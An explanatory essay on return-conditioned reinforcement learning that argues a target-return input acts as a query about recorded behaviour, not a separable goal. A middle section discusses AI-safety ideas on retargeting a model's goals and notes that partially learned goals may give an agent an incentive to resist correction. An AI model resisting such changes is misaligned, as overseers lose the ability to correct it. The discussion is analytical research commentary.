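# Whether a conditioning input counts as a system's objective

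## How a network is trained to act on a requested return

In reinforcement learning, a system uses numerical rewards to improve its choice of actions. In most methods, the system receives or predicts the reward. In 2019 researchers began to publish methods that make the reward an input instead. A user enters the total reward they want, and a neural network outputs actions that should achieve it. Changing the number often changes the behaviour. Some people take this as a sign that the network's goal is separate from its knowledge, so that the goal could be replaced without changing the knowledge. Whether the number is a goal in that sense depends largely on how training uses it, and the training is simple enough to follow by hand.

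### A corridor with three steps

In a simple example, a robot starts in cell 0 of a corridor of four cells, numbered 0 to 3. An episode, meaning one complete run, lasts three steps. At each step the robot either moves forward one cell or waits. Waiting earns a reward of 1, moving into cell 3 earns 5, and any other move earns 0.

These payments are the rewards, and moving and waiting are the actions. The state is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next, which here is the cell and the number of steps left. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Always moving is one policy, and choosing by coin toss at every step is another.

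The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Three moves return 5, three waits return 3, and every mixture returns less, since a single wait puts cell 3 out of reach. The return-to-go is the same sum counted from the present step to the end, $R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the last step. Suppose that someone recorded four episodes and then switched the robot off:

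| Episode | Actions | Rewards | Returns-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | move, move, move | 0, 0, 5 | 5, 5, 5 |
| B | wait, wait, wait | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| C | move, wait, wait | 0, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 1 |
| D | wait, move, wait | 1, 0, 1 | 2, 1, 1 |

A fixed set of recordings like this is called offline data. The learner cannot go back into the corridor to try something new. The policy or mixture of policies that produced the recordings is called the behaviour policy, and it may have been bad.

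The simplest use of such data is behaviour cloning. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes it as training a policy to predict the recorded action from the state. This works well if an expert made the recordings. In the corridor, two of the four episodes begin with a move and two with a wait, so a cloned policy would start with either action with equal probability and miss the 5 half the time.

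### Labelling actions in hindsight

In hindsight labelling, a program waits until an episode is over and all its rewards are known, then labels each action with the return that followed it. The network trains on the same task as before, predicting the recorded action, but now receives the return-to-go as a second input alongside the state. At the start of the corridor, the label 5 goes with moving, the label 3 goes with waiting, and the label 2 occurs once with each action. A network that fits these data will output "move" when it receives 5, "wait" when it receives 3, and equal probabilities for the two actions when it receives 2.

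Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, put the idea this way: the observed actions act as demonstrations for the observed outcomes. A clumsy episode is a perfectly good demonstration of how to get a clumsy result, so no recording goes to waste. Their training objective covers the whole family of methods:

$$\max_\theta \sum \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, \omega)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy it computes, and $\omega$ is an outcome that followed action $a_t$ in state $s_t$; the sum runs over the recorded steps. This is ordinary supervised learning, the procedure used to train image classifiers. Each input has a known right answer, and training adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable. The formula does not favour high returns, so an action that preceded a return of 2 counts as much as one that preceded a return of 5.

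Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues named this class of methods return-conditioned supervised learning in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022). A network trained this way is called a return-conditioned policy. Networks can also be conditioned on outcomes other than returns. Emmons and colleagues, for example, also use a state that the robot reached later in the episode, such as a location in a maze. Here, "conditioning input" means any input that someone sets from outside to select how a network behaves.

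In the same paper, Emmons and colleagues found that in every group of tasks they tried, a plain two-layer network was competitive with much more elaborate systems, including those built on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. The choice of outcome and the size of the network made a large difference. The researchers find it unsurprising that the best networks were rather big, since one set of weights has to represent the best policy and the policies for all the worse results.

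### Upside-down reinforcement learning

Schmidhuber (2019) introduced the method in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposing to feed rewards in as commands instead of predicting them. Each command has the form "get so much reward within so much time" and specifies a desired return and a horizon, the number of steps allowed to reach it. The training commands are constructed after the actions have been recorded. For any two moments in a recording, the program looks up how much reward came in between them and treats the actions as a correct response to a command for exactly that much reward in exactly that time. Because any pair of moments can be used, a single run of 1,000 steps yields about half a million examples.

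*Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019), the companion paper that turned the proposal into a working algorithm, uses a toy case to show why the horizon matters. In the first state, one action gives a reward of 2 but leads to a second state, where the only action gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. The other action in the first state gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode immediately. Both routes return 1 in total, so the horizon determines which action matches the command. For "return 1 in one step", the recorded action is the one that ends the episode immediately, and for "return 1 in two steps", it is the one that leads to the second state. In the paper's larger experiments, every training segment ran to the end of its episode, which makes the desired return a return-to-go.

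Srivastava and colleagues trained their agents on episodes the agents collected themselves, rather than on offline data. Each agent began with random actions, trained on the recordings, and then collected new episodes by acting on commands for particular returns. The program drew these returns from a range that started at the average of the best episodes so far and ended one standard deviation above it. It added the new episodes to the store and kept only the highest-scoring ones. The pressure toward high returns therefore came from which recordings the program kept and which commands it issued. The basic agent, they write, "neither predicts values nor explicitly maximizes them". They also note that an agent trained mostly on good episodes may not reliably obey a command for a poor one.

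They also found that results varied wildly from run to run when they joined the command to the state as one long input. A network can lower its training error while giving the command almost no weight, especially early on, when the recordings are similar. To address this, they used an architecture in which the command multiplies other signals inside the network, so the network cannot easily learn to ignore it. Emmons and colleagues later got good results with plain joining, after carefully tuning network size and regularisation. A trained network therefore responds to the command partly because of its designers' choices.

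### Decision Transformer

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) applied the same kind of training to transformers and offline data. It represents each episode as a repeating sequence of return-to-go, state and action. A learned layer turns each item into a vector of the same size and adds a marker for the time step. The transformer receives a window of the most recent steps, 20 for most of the simulated robots and 30 or 50 for Atari video games, and predicts the action at each step. A mask hides later items, so the prediction can draw only on the current state, the current return-to-go and what came before. During training, however, the return-to-go itself summarizes what came after, and the method depends on that information.

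The loss is the mismatch between predicted and recorded actions. Chen and colleagues found that having the network also predict the next state or the return did not improve performance, and left this out. The standard loss therefore has no term for an action's consequences. Whether the network represents consequences anyway depends on its internals and can't be determined from the loss.

Chen and colleagues trained the same architecture on Atari games with and without the requested return as an input, using 500,000 of the 50 million steps recorded by an earlier game-learning agent. On a scale where 100 is a professional human player's score, the version with returns scored 267.5 against 138.9 in Breakout and 106.1 against 85.2 in Pong. The two were close in Seaquest (2.5 and 2.1), and the version without returns was slightly ahead in Qbert (17.3 to 15.4). These scores are averages over three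 training runs, and the 267.5 in Breakout has a spread of 97.5, so they support little more than the claim that the input helps in some games.

### The loop at run time

After training, the weights stay fixed and the user supplies the return-to-go, which came from the recordings during training. This requested value is called the target return.

1. Set a target return for the episode.
2. Feed the network the target, the current state and the recent history, and take the action it outputs.
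3. Execute the action. The environment gives back a reward and a new state.
4. Subtract the reward from the target.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new target and the new state, until the episode ends.

In the corridor with a target of 5, the network outputs "move", the reward is 0, and the target stays at 5. The same happens in cell 1. In cell 2, the last move gives a reward of 5 and the target drops to 0. With a target of 3, the network first outputs "wait", which gives a reward of 1 and leaves a target of 2. In cell 0, the label 2 with two steps left is paired with waiting, and so is the label 1 at the last step. The robot therefore waits both times and collects a total of 3.

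The subtraction keeps the input in line with the training data. If the target had stayed at 3 after the first wait, the network would have received a combination that occurs nowhere in the recordings, because nobody can collect 3 from cell 0 in two steps. Srivastava and colleagues raise this point against a related method by Kumar, Peng and Levine, which held the number constant through the episode. If every step gives a reward of 1, states from late in an episode are paired with small numbers in training, but at run time that method would pair them with the large number from the start. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) argues that the subtraction rule also makes the past targets in the Decision Transformer's input redundant for the current decision.

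The loop does not specify where the first target comes from, and practice varies widely. For most of the simulated robots, Chen and colleagues used the score of an expert. For Atari, they used either about the highest return in the data or about five times that. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) reports that users generally start with a target above the highest return theoretically possible, to push the network toward its better behaviour. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) describes variants in which a second network predicts a suitable target, so that no person picks it. In one small demonstration, Chen and colleagues let the transformer generate the target itself. They trained it on 1,000 random walks through a graph of 20 nodes, with a reward of −1 for every step away from the goal, and weighted its return predictions in favour of short paths.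 Its routes came close to the shortest ones, although no expert had contributed to the data.

Ideally, then, a single trained network amounts to a family of policies, one for each target return, as *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes. How closely the returns users get follow the targets they set is an empirical question.

### The contrast with learning values

Most reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction. A value-based method such as Q-learning estimates the return to expect after each action in a given state, then picks the action with the highest estimate. At the start of the corridor, the estimates would be 5 for moving and 3 for waiting, so the robot moves, and the user can't enter a number to make it wait. Srivastava and colleagues describe their own network as this function turned upside down, with a return as input and an action as output. However,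 a value is an average over all the returns that might follow, while a hindsight label is the total from one actual run. The corridor involves no chance, so there the two are equal as long as the later actions are the same. Chen and colleagues suspect that maximising a learned estimate itself causes problems, because it tends to select actions whose estimates are too high. Their method omits this step and doesn't explicitly compare actions by their expected results, either in training or at run time, so any tendency toward high returns must come from the data and the number the user enters.

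### One input, two roles

In training, the 5 beside the first action of episode A records the total that followed the robot's move. At run time, the user enters 5 as a request, before the robot has moved. In both cases the network receives the same value at the same input and applies the same weights to it. Srivastava and colleagues state explicitly that the training examples come from commands the agent achieved, whatever the original command was. In Schmidhuber's version for networks with memory, the program also rewrites the earlier commands in the history to match what happened, so that the network always acts as if it had achieved everything it was told to do.

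Words such as "command" and "desired return" describe how the user treats the number, but may or may not describe how the network uses it. On the query reading, the number is a query about which actions accompanied a given result in the training data, and the network outputs those actions. On the objective reading, the number specifies a result, and the network selects actions because of their consequences for that result. With a target of 5 in the corridor, both readings predict three moves forward.

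## The argument that a goal input is a separable, swappable goal

Replacing a target of 5 with a target of 3 makes the corridor robot wait instead of move, with no retraining. The inference from this effect to a separate goal has three premises and a conclusion:

1. One input to the network specifies a result.
2. Changing that input while the weights stay fixed redirects the network's behaviour to the new result.
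3. Anything that a user can exchange while the rest stays fixed is separate from the rest.
4. Therefore, the network holds its goal apart from its knowledge.

This numbered form is a reconstruction, as researchers usually state the parts separately, often while addressing another question. Premise 1 is already part of the field's vocabulary. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of agents that take a goal as an input, describes their behaviour as affected by "the goal they pursue", without distinguishing the input from the thing pursued. *Goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning* (2022) notes that reinforcement learning allows a formal distinction between capabilities, roughly an understanding of how the environment works, and goals, roughly the reward function. That distinction holds in the mathematical description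 of a task, but a network trained on the task may not store the two separately.

In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that discussions of AI risk tend to divide a system into a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine", and to imagine that training can change the contents of the slot without altering the engine. He doesn't endorse this picture, and considers it very much an open question whether real networks are structured this way.

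Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, bases a proposal on the same picture. He assumes that an advanced system contains a general-purpose search process and an internal concept of whatever its developers want. The developers would find both and point the search at the concept. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* (2024) follows this plan and loosely defines an agent's goal as whatever determines what the search is currently directed towards. Bloom (2023), in *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, suggests return-conditioned networks as a simple setting for practising this kind of retargeting. But Wentworth assumes that the search exists, whereas the numbered argument's evidence for a separate goal is the effect of an input.

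If the inference worked, developers could correct a wrong goal by typing in a different one. The usual alternative is more training, which is slower and which the system may resist. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) points out that many partially learned goals give an agent an incentive to avoid further changes to them. Wentworth claims that retargeting would keep a system from ending up with a different goal from the one its developers intended. The developers would still have to choose the right goal, and he doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

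### Three senses of "separable"

An input has a *separate channel* if the user can set it independently of the other inputs. The target return in a Decision Transformer has one, because it enters the sequence as its own item. A separate channel is a feature of the design and does not guarantee that the input will steer behaviour. *Lifting Embodied World Models for Planning and Control* (2026) gave a policy for body movements an observation of the goal as an input. The policy produced coherent movements, but the observation did not meaningfully steer them towards the goal. Adding waypoints as a further input provided that steering.

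An input has a *separate effect* if changing it alone changes the actions. According to Premise 2, the target return has a separate effect, and changing it shifts the actions in the requested direction. Experiments can test both claims, but we accept them for now.

An input has a *separate role* if it supplies the result to aim for, while knowledge shared by all targets supplies the consequences of actions. A full account of what makes an input an objective needs more than this, but two small programs for the corridor are enough to show the difference between an input that only affects behavior and one that has a separate role.

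One program is a table with a row for each state, a column for each target, and an action in each entry. In the row for the starting state, the entry under 5 is "move" and the entry under 3 is "wait". The other program is a planner that stores the rules of the corridor, calculates the total reward for every possible sequence of actions, and picks a sequence whose total matches the target. If the user changes only the target, from 5 to 3, both programs wait three times instead of moving three times.

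Suppose that the reward for entering cell 3 rises from 5 to 9. In the planner, someone has to change one number, and a target of 9 then produces three moves. The table has no column for 9, and its column for 5 still leads to three moves, which now earn 9, so someone has to rewrite the entries. The planner stores its information about the corridor in one place and uses it for every target, while each entry in the table combines a fact about the corridor with a fact about the request. Premises 1 and 2 are true of the table, but the conclusion is false.

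The fault is in premise 3. If "separate" means having a separate effect, the premise is true but adds nothing to premise 2. The conclusion requires the goal input to have a separate role, and being able to swap it does not show that it has one. A trained network's weights stay fixed when a user changes any input, including the state. If a user told the network that the robot was in cell 2 when it was in cell 0, the behaviour might change, but nobody would conclude that the cell number is a goal. The target return looks different because of premise 1, which describes what the user means by the number.

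Researchers can make the same unwarranted inference when they exchange parts inside a network. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent (2025)* describes such an exchange in an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to play Craftax, a game resembling Minecraft. The researcher retrained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one for hunting cows, and then transplanted some of the changed weights into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough to make the original perform as well on the new task as the retrained copy. But each set of weights served a particular goal, and the researcher found no single place in the network where an arbitrary goal could be inserted. He interprets the result as a strengthening of goal-specific reflexes. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a maze-solving network and found eleven internal channels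 that track the location of a goal. Changing these channels partly controlled where the network went, although the network represented the goal redundantly in several places.

Bloom's Decision Transformer gives limited evidence of the same thing, with a target return as the conditioning input. This tiny network plays a grid game in which reaching a goal square earns a positive reward and hitting a wall or a moving obstacle earns −1. The target has its own channel and a clear effect, but Bloom found what look like separate rules inside the network, each linking a target and a feature of the current view to an action. One component kept the network away from the goal square at targets of −1 and 0, and another kept it away from obstacles at targets of 0 and above. This is closer to the table than to the planner. However, Bloom calls the analysis a proof of concept rather than rigorous evidence,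 and a one-layer network has little capacity for planning.

Many systems fall between a pure table and a pure planner. A chess program's search through possible moves looks like an engine that could serve any goal, but the program also relies on rules for judging positions and on stored endgames, both made for winning. If it were told to keep as many pawns as possible, the search would still run, but much of that knowledge would be useless. Carlsmith similarly notes that a bond trader's rules of thumb may work better than explicit reasoning in the bond market but fail in another market. Training on a narrow range of tasks can reward this sort of specialised knowledge, so we should not expect a neat division between goal and engine by default.

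### What competence at many goals would prove

A defender of the argument can reply that the corridor needs only a few table entries, but a network that handles a vast range of requests in a complicated environment can't plausibly have learned every answer separately, so it must have learned how the environment works. The best support for the argument is *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), which proves a precise version of this claim.

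The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Every state must be reachable from every other, the transition probabilities must not change over time, and the agent must see the full state. The agent is a deterministic policy that takes the history and a goal as inputs. The simplest goals are conditions such as "be in this state at the next step" or "reach that state eventually". Composite goals arrange these in sequences, or join sequences with "or". The depth of a composite goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

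The agent must also be competent. For every composite goal up to some depth $n$ greater than 1, its probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable probability. Richens and colleagues then show how to estimate the environment's transition probabilities from the policy alone. They prove that each estimate $\hat p$ satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

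where $p$ is the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.11 at depth 51 and 0.05 at depth 201. These estimated probabilities are the "world model" of the title, a term that, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers use for many different things.

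The proof gives the agent choices that reveal how likely an outcome is. Suppose a push opens a certain door with an unknown probability. The agent receives the goal of either stepping left first and then having the door open at most $k$ times in 100 pushes, or stepping right first and then having it open more than $k$ times. An optimal agent's first step shows which outcome is more likely. If the true probability is 0.3, the agent steps right for every $k$ up to 29 and left from 30 onwards, so the switching point reveals the probability. The proof needs only a small set of such goals. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

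A target return does not meet these conditions. The user of a return-conditioned policy can enter a total, but can't name states, put them in order or offer a choice between two sequences, so the user can't pose any equivalent of the questions that reveal the probabilities. Even if the running total were part of the state, "end with a total of 5" would be a single condition with a depth of 1. At that depth the denominator in the formula is zero and the bound gives no information. Richens and colleagues also prove that when an agent is optimal only for goals about the next step, no procedure can recover even part of the transition probabilities from its policy.

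The environment often fails the theorem's conditions too. The theorem requires that the agent can return to earlier states, but the corridor's state includes the number of steps left, so the robot never can. The theorem also assumes that the agent achieves its goals nearly as often as possible, but whether it does so for a target return would have to be measured. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and agents that see only part of the state. It also uses simpler goals, but their number still grows exponentially with depth, and the theorem still doesn't cover a goal input that is a single number.

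If a network met the conditions, the theorem would establish that it contains knowledge of its environment, but not that this knowledge is separate from the goal. The theorem makes no assumptions about architecture, so it also applies to a table that lists the right action for every history and goal. Someone could calculate the transition probabilities from such a table, although the table never uses them. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their calculation also takes the goal as given to work out the model, so it can't show that the input counts as a goal.

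### Changing the level and changing the content

Even if a network did give the target return a separate role, the user could swap less than the word "goal" suggests. In a return-conditioned policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, R)$, the user chooses the value of $R$, but its meaning comes from the reward function used to calculate the labels before training. A different value therefore changes the level of the request but not its content, which depends on what earns reward.

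In a game where coins add to the score and gems don't, a developer can request more coins by raising the target score from 10 to 50, but can't request gems with any number. To make gems a possible target, the developer would have to count the gems collected in each recorded episode, relabel every action and train again. Even that won't work if the recordings don't show who picked up gems.

This can be hard to see from behaviour, because a level may happen to coincide with some other content in the data. If the only players who finished with no coins were gem hunters, a target of 0 would make the network collect gems, as if the user had asked for gems rather than for no coins. If those players had instead put down the controller, the same target would make the network stand still.

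*Decision Transformer Pocket*, a small one-person demonstration on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has this structure. In its corridor, a nearby prize gives a reward of 0.4 and a treasure behind a locked door gives 1.0. The network took the nearby prize in all 300 episodes with a target of 0.4 and the treasure in all 300 with a target of 1.0. The author also trained a much smaller network on the same states and actions without a target, and describes it as unable to "switch intention". But the two targets lead to different prizes only because the prizes gave different rewards in the training recordings. If someone swapped the rewards after training, a target of 1.0 would still send the network to the treasure at first. Its weights would be unchanged, and its inputs would be the same until a reward arrived, so its action probabilities would be the same too.

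In Bloom's grid game, hitting a wall and hitting an obstacle both earn −1, so a target of −1 doesn't specify which to hit. The network hit obstacles and avoided walls, and Bloom attributes the stronger avoidance of walls to how he had encoded the grid as numbers.

Developers can make the goal's content adjustable by training with a richer input. Some of Emmons and colleagues' networks take a maze location as input, so users can request different places. A network trained on separate counts of coins and gems could let users request either. Users can still choose only among outcomes that someone labelled before training. The goal's content can also come from the state. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator* (2023), a Decision Transformer learns a memory task in which an object in the observation indicates where to go. Changing that object changes the destination,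 which the target return alone does not specify.

This limits how far a developer can correct a goal without retraining. A developer who asked for too many coins can enter a smaller number, but if the score should have counted gems, entering a different number won't fix it.

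## The target return as a question about recorded behaviour

Training adjusts a return-conditioned policy only to make the recorded actions more probable. With unlimited recordings and a large enough network, the loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the recorded frequencies. If 30% of the recorded steps with a certain state and return-to-go have the action "wait", a perfectly trained network gives "wait" a probability of 30% for that state and target. We can therefore work out how such a network responds to a target return without knowing what goes on inside it.

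### What a perfectly trained network computes

Consider all the recorded steps in a state $s$. To find the share that have both action $a$ and return-to-go $R$, we can take the share with action $a$ and multiply it by the fraction of those steps that went on to return $R$. We can also start from the share that returned $R$ and multiply it by the fraction of those steps that had action $a$. Both calculations give the same number:

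$$\beta(a \mid s)\,P(R \mid s,a) = P(R \mid s)\,P(a \mid s,R)$$

Here $\beta$ is the behaviour policy. The last factor is what the network learns to output, and dividing by $P(R \mid s)$ isolates it. The result is Bayes' rule:

$$P(a \mid s,R) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(R \mid s,a)}{P(R \mid s)}$$

Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive the same formula and describe it as the behaviour policy, re-weighted by the distribution of future returns.

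The factor $\beta(a \mid s)$ is how often the people or programs that made the recordings chose action $a$ in state $s$. It describes their behaviour rather than the environment, so it would be different if other players had made the recordings, even though every action would still have the same effects. If nobody ever took an action in state $s$, the factor is zero and so is the network's probability for that action, however good its results would have been.

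The factor $P(R \mid s,a)$ is how often a return of $R$ followed the action. It is the only part of the formula that reflects consequences. What followed an action in the recordings depended on the environment, but also on what the same players did next, and sometimes on things they knew that were not recorded.

The divisor $P(R \mid s)$ is how often a return of $R$ followed from this state, whatever action was taken. It is the same for all actions, so it only makes the probabilities add up to 1. It would show a user how common the requested result was, but the network outputs only the action probabilities. A commenter on the forum post *On Goal-Models* lists as one oddity of Decision Transformers that the user can't necessarily ask how likely the goal is.

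We can check the formula on the corridor. Half of the four recorded episodes begin with a move, half of those returned 2, and half of all four episodes returned 2. The formula gives $0.5 \times 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.5$, which matches the equal probabilities we read off the table earlier.

According to the formula, a target raises the probability of any action that the target result followed more often than average and lowers the others, so the network favours actions that lead to the requested result. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studies the general practice of imitating only the episodes that succeeded, where success can be any yes-or-no result, such as a return of exactly 5. He proves that exact imitation of these episodes succeeds at least as often as the behaviour policy did, provided the state includes everything that the behaviour policy acted on.

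The gain can be tiny, though. In Russo's example, a machine has two levers. One pays out 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%, and the recorded player pulled each of them half the time. The better lever accounts for 50.5% of the successful pulls, so the conditioned policy pulls it 50.5% of the time. This raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. With enough data, a learner could easily identify the better lever and pull it every time, raising the success rate to 50.5%, so conditioning achieves 1% of the possible improvement.

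Russo also gives the exact size of the gain for a single decision. The relative improvement in the success rate equals the squared coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of the actions' success rates. Each action is weighted by how often the behaviour policy took it. For the two levers, the relative improvement is $(0.005/0.5)^2 = 0.0001$, which multiplied by the 50% success rate gives the 0.005 percentage points above.

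Rare actions gain little probability for a related reason. Since $P(R \mid s,a)$ is at most 1, the network's probability for an action is at most $\beta(a \mid s)/P(R \mid s)$. Suppose that half of all recorded episodes reached the target and that 1% of them began with an action that never fails. The network will choose this action at most 2% of the time, while a policy that selected actions for their consequences would choose it every time.

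### A gamble that sometimes pays the requested amount

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a case in which the two policies differ greatly. Each episode is a single choice. A safe action always gives a reward of 1. A gamble gives 1 half the time and −6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. The full version includes another gamble, which a target of 1 rules out because its reward is never exactly 1.

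Suppose the data contain 100 gambles and 100 safe choices. Of these, 50 gambles and all 100 safe choices returned 1. Gambles make up a third of the 150 episodes with that return, so a perfectly trained network with a target of 1 gambles one time in three. Its average reward is $\tfrac{1}{3}(-2.5) + \tfrac{2}{3}(1) = -0.17$, although the safe action would have returned 1 every time.

Now suppose that the recorded players gambled more, so that the data contain 180 gambles and 20 safe choices. The episodes that returned 1 are then 90 gambles and 20 safe choices. The network gambles 82% of the time and averages about −1.86. Paster and colleagues give only the figures for equal shares, and the other rows in this table are our own arithmetic from the same formula:

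| Gambles in the data | Gambles at a target of 1 | Episodes that pay 1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 97% | 0.82 |
| 50% | 33% | 83% | −0.17 |
| 90% | 82% | 59% | −1.86 |

The request and the payoffs are the same in every row. Only how often the recorded players gambled changes, and the network's behaviour changes with it. The query reading predicts this, because the answer to a question about who got 1 in the past depends on who played.

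The objective reading predicts the safe action in every row, whether the supposed objective is to receive exactly 1 as often as possible, to come as close to 1 as possible on average, or to earn as much as possible. The network's gambling rate is the correct answer to the problem it was trained on, not a mistake in pursuing one of these objectives, as a person with a goal might make. Mistakes that come from ignorance should become rarer as the learner sees more examples, but this network gambles even with unlimited data and no prediction errors.

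Paster and colleagues phrase that problem as a question the agent asks while assuming that the desired outcome will happen: "in my experience what action do I typically take next". The assumption is misleading because selecting the episodes that returned 1 removes every lost gamble, so gambling always succeeds in the episodes that remain. No policy could produce such a set of episodes in the real environment. Russo writes that a policy that imitates the actions of the successful episodes "cannot re-create the luck".

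Conditioning still helps somewhat in this example. With equal shares, the recorded players received a return of 1 in 75% of episodes and the network receives it in 83%, in line with Russo's result. But his guarantee covers the chance of getting the requested return, while a user who enters a high number usually wants a high average, which conditioning can lower. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, with numbers filled in, a safe action always returns 0.9 and a gamble returns 1 with a probability of 10% and otherwise 0. Both actions are equally common in the data, where the average return is 0.5. Only the gamble ever returns 1, so a network given a target of 1 gambles every time and averages 0.1.

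That last case fits both readings, because a policy whose objective was to receive exactly 1 would also gamble, since only the gamble can return 1. The user's mistake was to ask for 1, and a target of 0.9 would have produced the safe action. Paster and colleagues' example distinguishes the readings better because the safe action satisfies the request perfectly and the network still doesn't reliably take it.

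Sometimes no target makes the network favour the better action. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, again with numbers filled in, a good action returns 1 with a probability of 90% but makes up only 10% of the data, while a bad action returns 1 with a probability of 10% and makes up the rest. The only returns in the data are 0 and 1. At a target of 1, the good action's weight is $0.1 \times 0.9$ and the bad action's is $0.9 \times 0.1$. The network therefore chooses each half the time, because the good action's higher success rate is exactly offset by how rarely the players chose it.

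Russo finds a similar effect when success means exceeding a threshold. He simulates a choice among 100 actions, recorded equally often. One reliably yields a reward of about 0.9, while the other 99 have rewards that average 0.5 and are mostly close to 0 or 1. Imitating the episodes above a moderately high threshold selects the reliable action and greatly improves the average reward. When the threshold is near the top of the reward range, the volatile actions exceed it more often than the reliable one, and the average reward falls below that of the data.

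### Results in Gambling, Connect Four and 2048

Real networks only approximate the formula, so Paster and colleagues also trained some on three tasks. Each task involved chance and had a best possible average return of 1.

- **Gambling** is the example above, with both gambles and 100,000 steps of random play as data.
- In **Connect Four**, a win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The opponent plays perfectly, except that it sometimes fails to block the rightmost column. Half of the data come from a player that is nearly perfect itself, and half from one that drops every piece in the rightmost column and hopes. The data contain a million steps.
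- **2048** is a sliding puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. The player earns 1 for building a tile of 128, and nothing otherwise. The five million steps of data mix random play with that of a trained agent.

The table compares the scores of a return-conditioned policy, a plain network with three hidden layers, with those of Conservative Q-Learning, a value-based method that learns from the same recordings. Each score for the return-conditioned policy is the best that any target return produced. Numbers in brackets are standard deviations over three training runs.

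| Task | Return-conditioned policy | Conservative Q-Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.05 (0.27) | 1.0 (0.0) |
| Connect Four | 0.24 (0.15) | 0.61 (0.05) |
| 2048 | 0.56 (0.03) | 0.7 (0.09) |

A Decision Transformer also failed to earn a positive average in Gambling and won 2048 about 60% of the time at best. The Gambling score is the clearest evidence, because the formula predicts −0.17 for a target of 1, and the measured −0.05 is well within the spread. The value-based method's perfect score shows that the data contained enough information to find the safe action.

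The other two games are harder to interpret. Conservative Q-Learning also falls short of 1 there, so part of the gap may come from the difficulty of learning the game. In Connect Four, luck could mislead the network because some recorded wins came from careful play and others from an opponent's lapse on the right, and a request for a win covers both. In 2048, Paster and colleagues varied the amount of data from 5% of the recordings to all of them, and the return-conditioned policy did not improve with more data. This would be expected if the problem lies in the question, but surprising if the network only needed more data.

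The researchers designed these tasks to expose the problem because most of the usual benchmarks involve little randomness. Others had raised the issue before them. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) cites earlier counter-examples in which related methods fail to converge on a good policy when they collect their own data in a stochastic environment. Paster and colleagues also propose fixing the problem by replacing the return in the labels with an average over similar episodes.

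### Demonstrators who knew more than the network

In the gambling example, at least, the recorded results of each action are accurate. A gamble returns 1 half the time, both in the data and when the network takes it. The recorded results would not be accurate for the network if the recorded players acted on information that it lacks.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate this with two boxes. A prize is equally likely to be in either box, and the other box contains a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the correct box. The recordings include which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. Every box opened in the recordings therefore contains a prize. A network trained on them will open either box with equal probability. If it also predicts what it will find, it will predict a prize with certainty,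 but it will find a frog half the time.

The prediction is correct for the expert, because the expert's choice of box 1 is good evidence that the prize is there. The network has no information about where the prize is, so its choice of box 1 is not evidence of the prize's location. Statisticians write the probability of a prize *given that* someone opened box 1 as $P(\text{prize} \mid \text{box 1})$, which is 1 in the recordings. They write the probability of a prize if someone opens box 1 without regard to its contents as $P(\text{prize} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{box 1}))$, which is ½. The formula for the return-conditioned policy uses the first probability, but choosing an action for its consequences requires the second.

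Ortega and colleagues call the result a self-delusion and apply the same reasoning to goals and returns. In the recordings, a return is evidence about hidden facts, such as where the prize was or how a coin landed. A target typed in by a user provides no such evidence, but the network can't distinguish it from a recorded return and so processes it as if it did.

With only two boxes, the network loses nothing by this, since nobody who lacks the expert's knowledge can do better than half. But it can win less often than it should when there is an alternative to guessing. Suppose we add a button that releases the prize 80% of the time for anyone. Half of the recorded players can see into the boxes and open the right one, while the other half can't and press the button. The players who opened a box always won, and those who pressed the button won 80% of the time. When a user requests a prize,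 the formula gives opening a box a probability of $0.5/(0.5+0.4)$, or 56%. The network has to guess which box to open, so it wins 63% of the time overall. Pressing the button every time would win 80%, and the recorded players won 90%.

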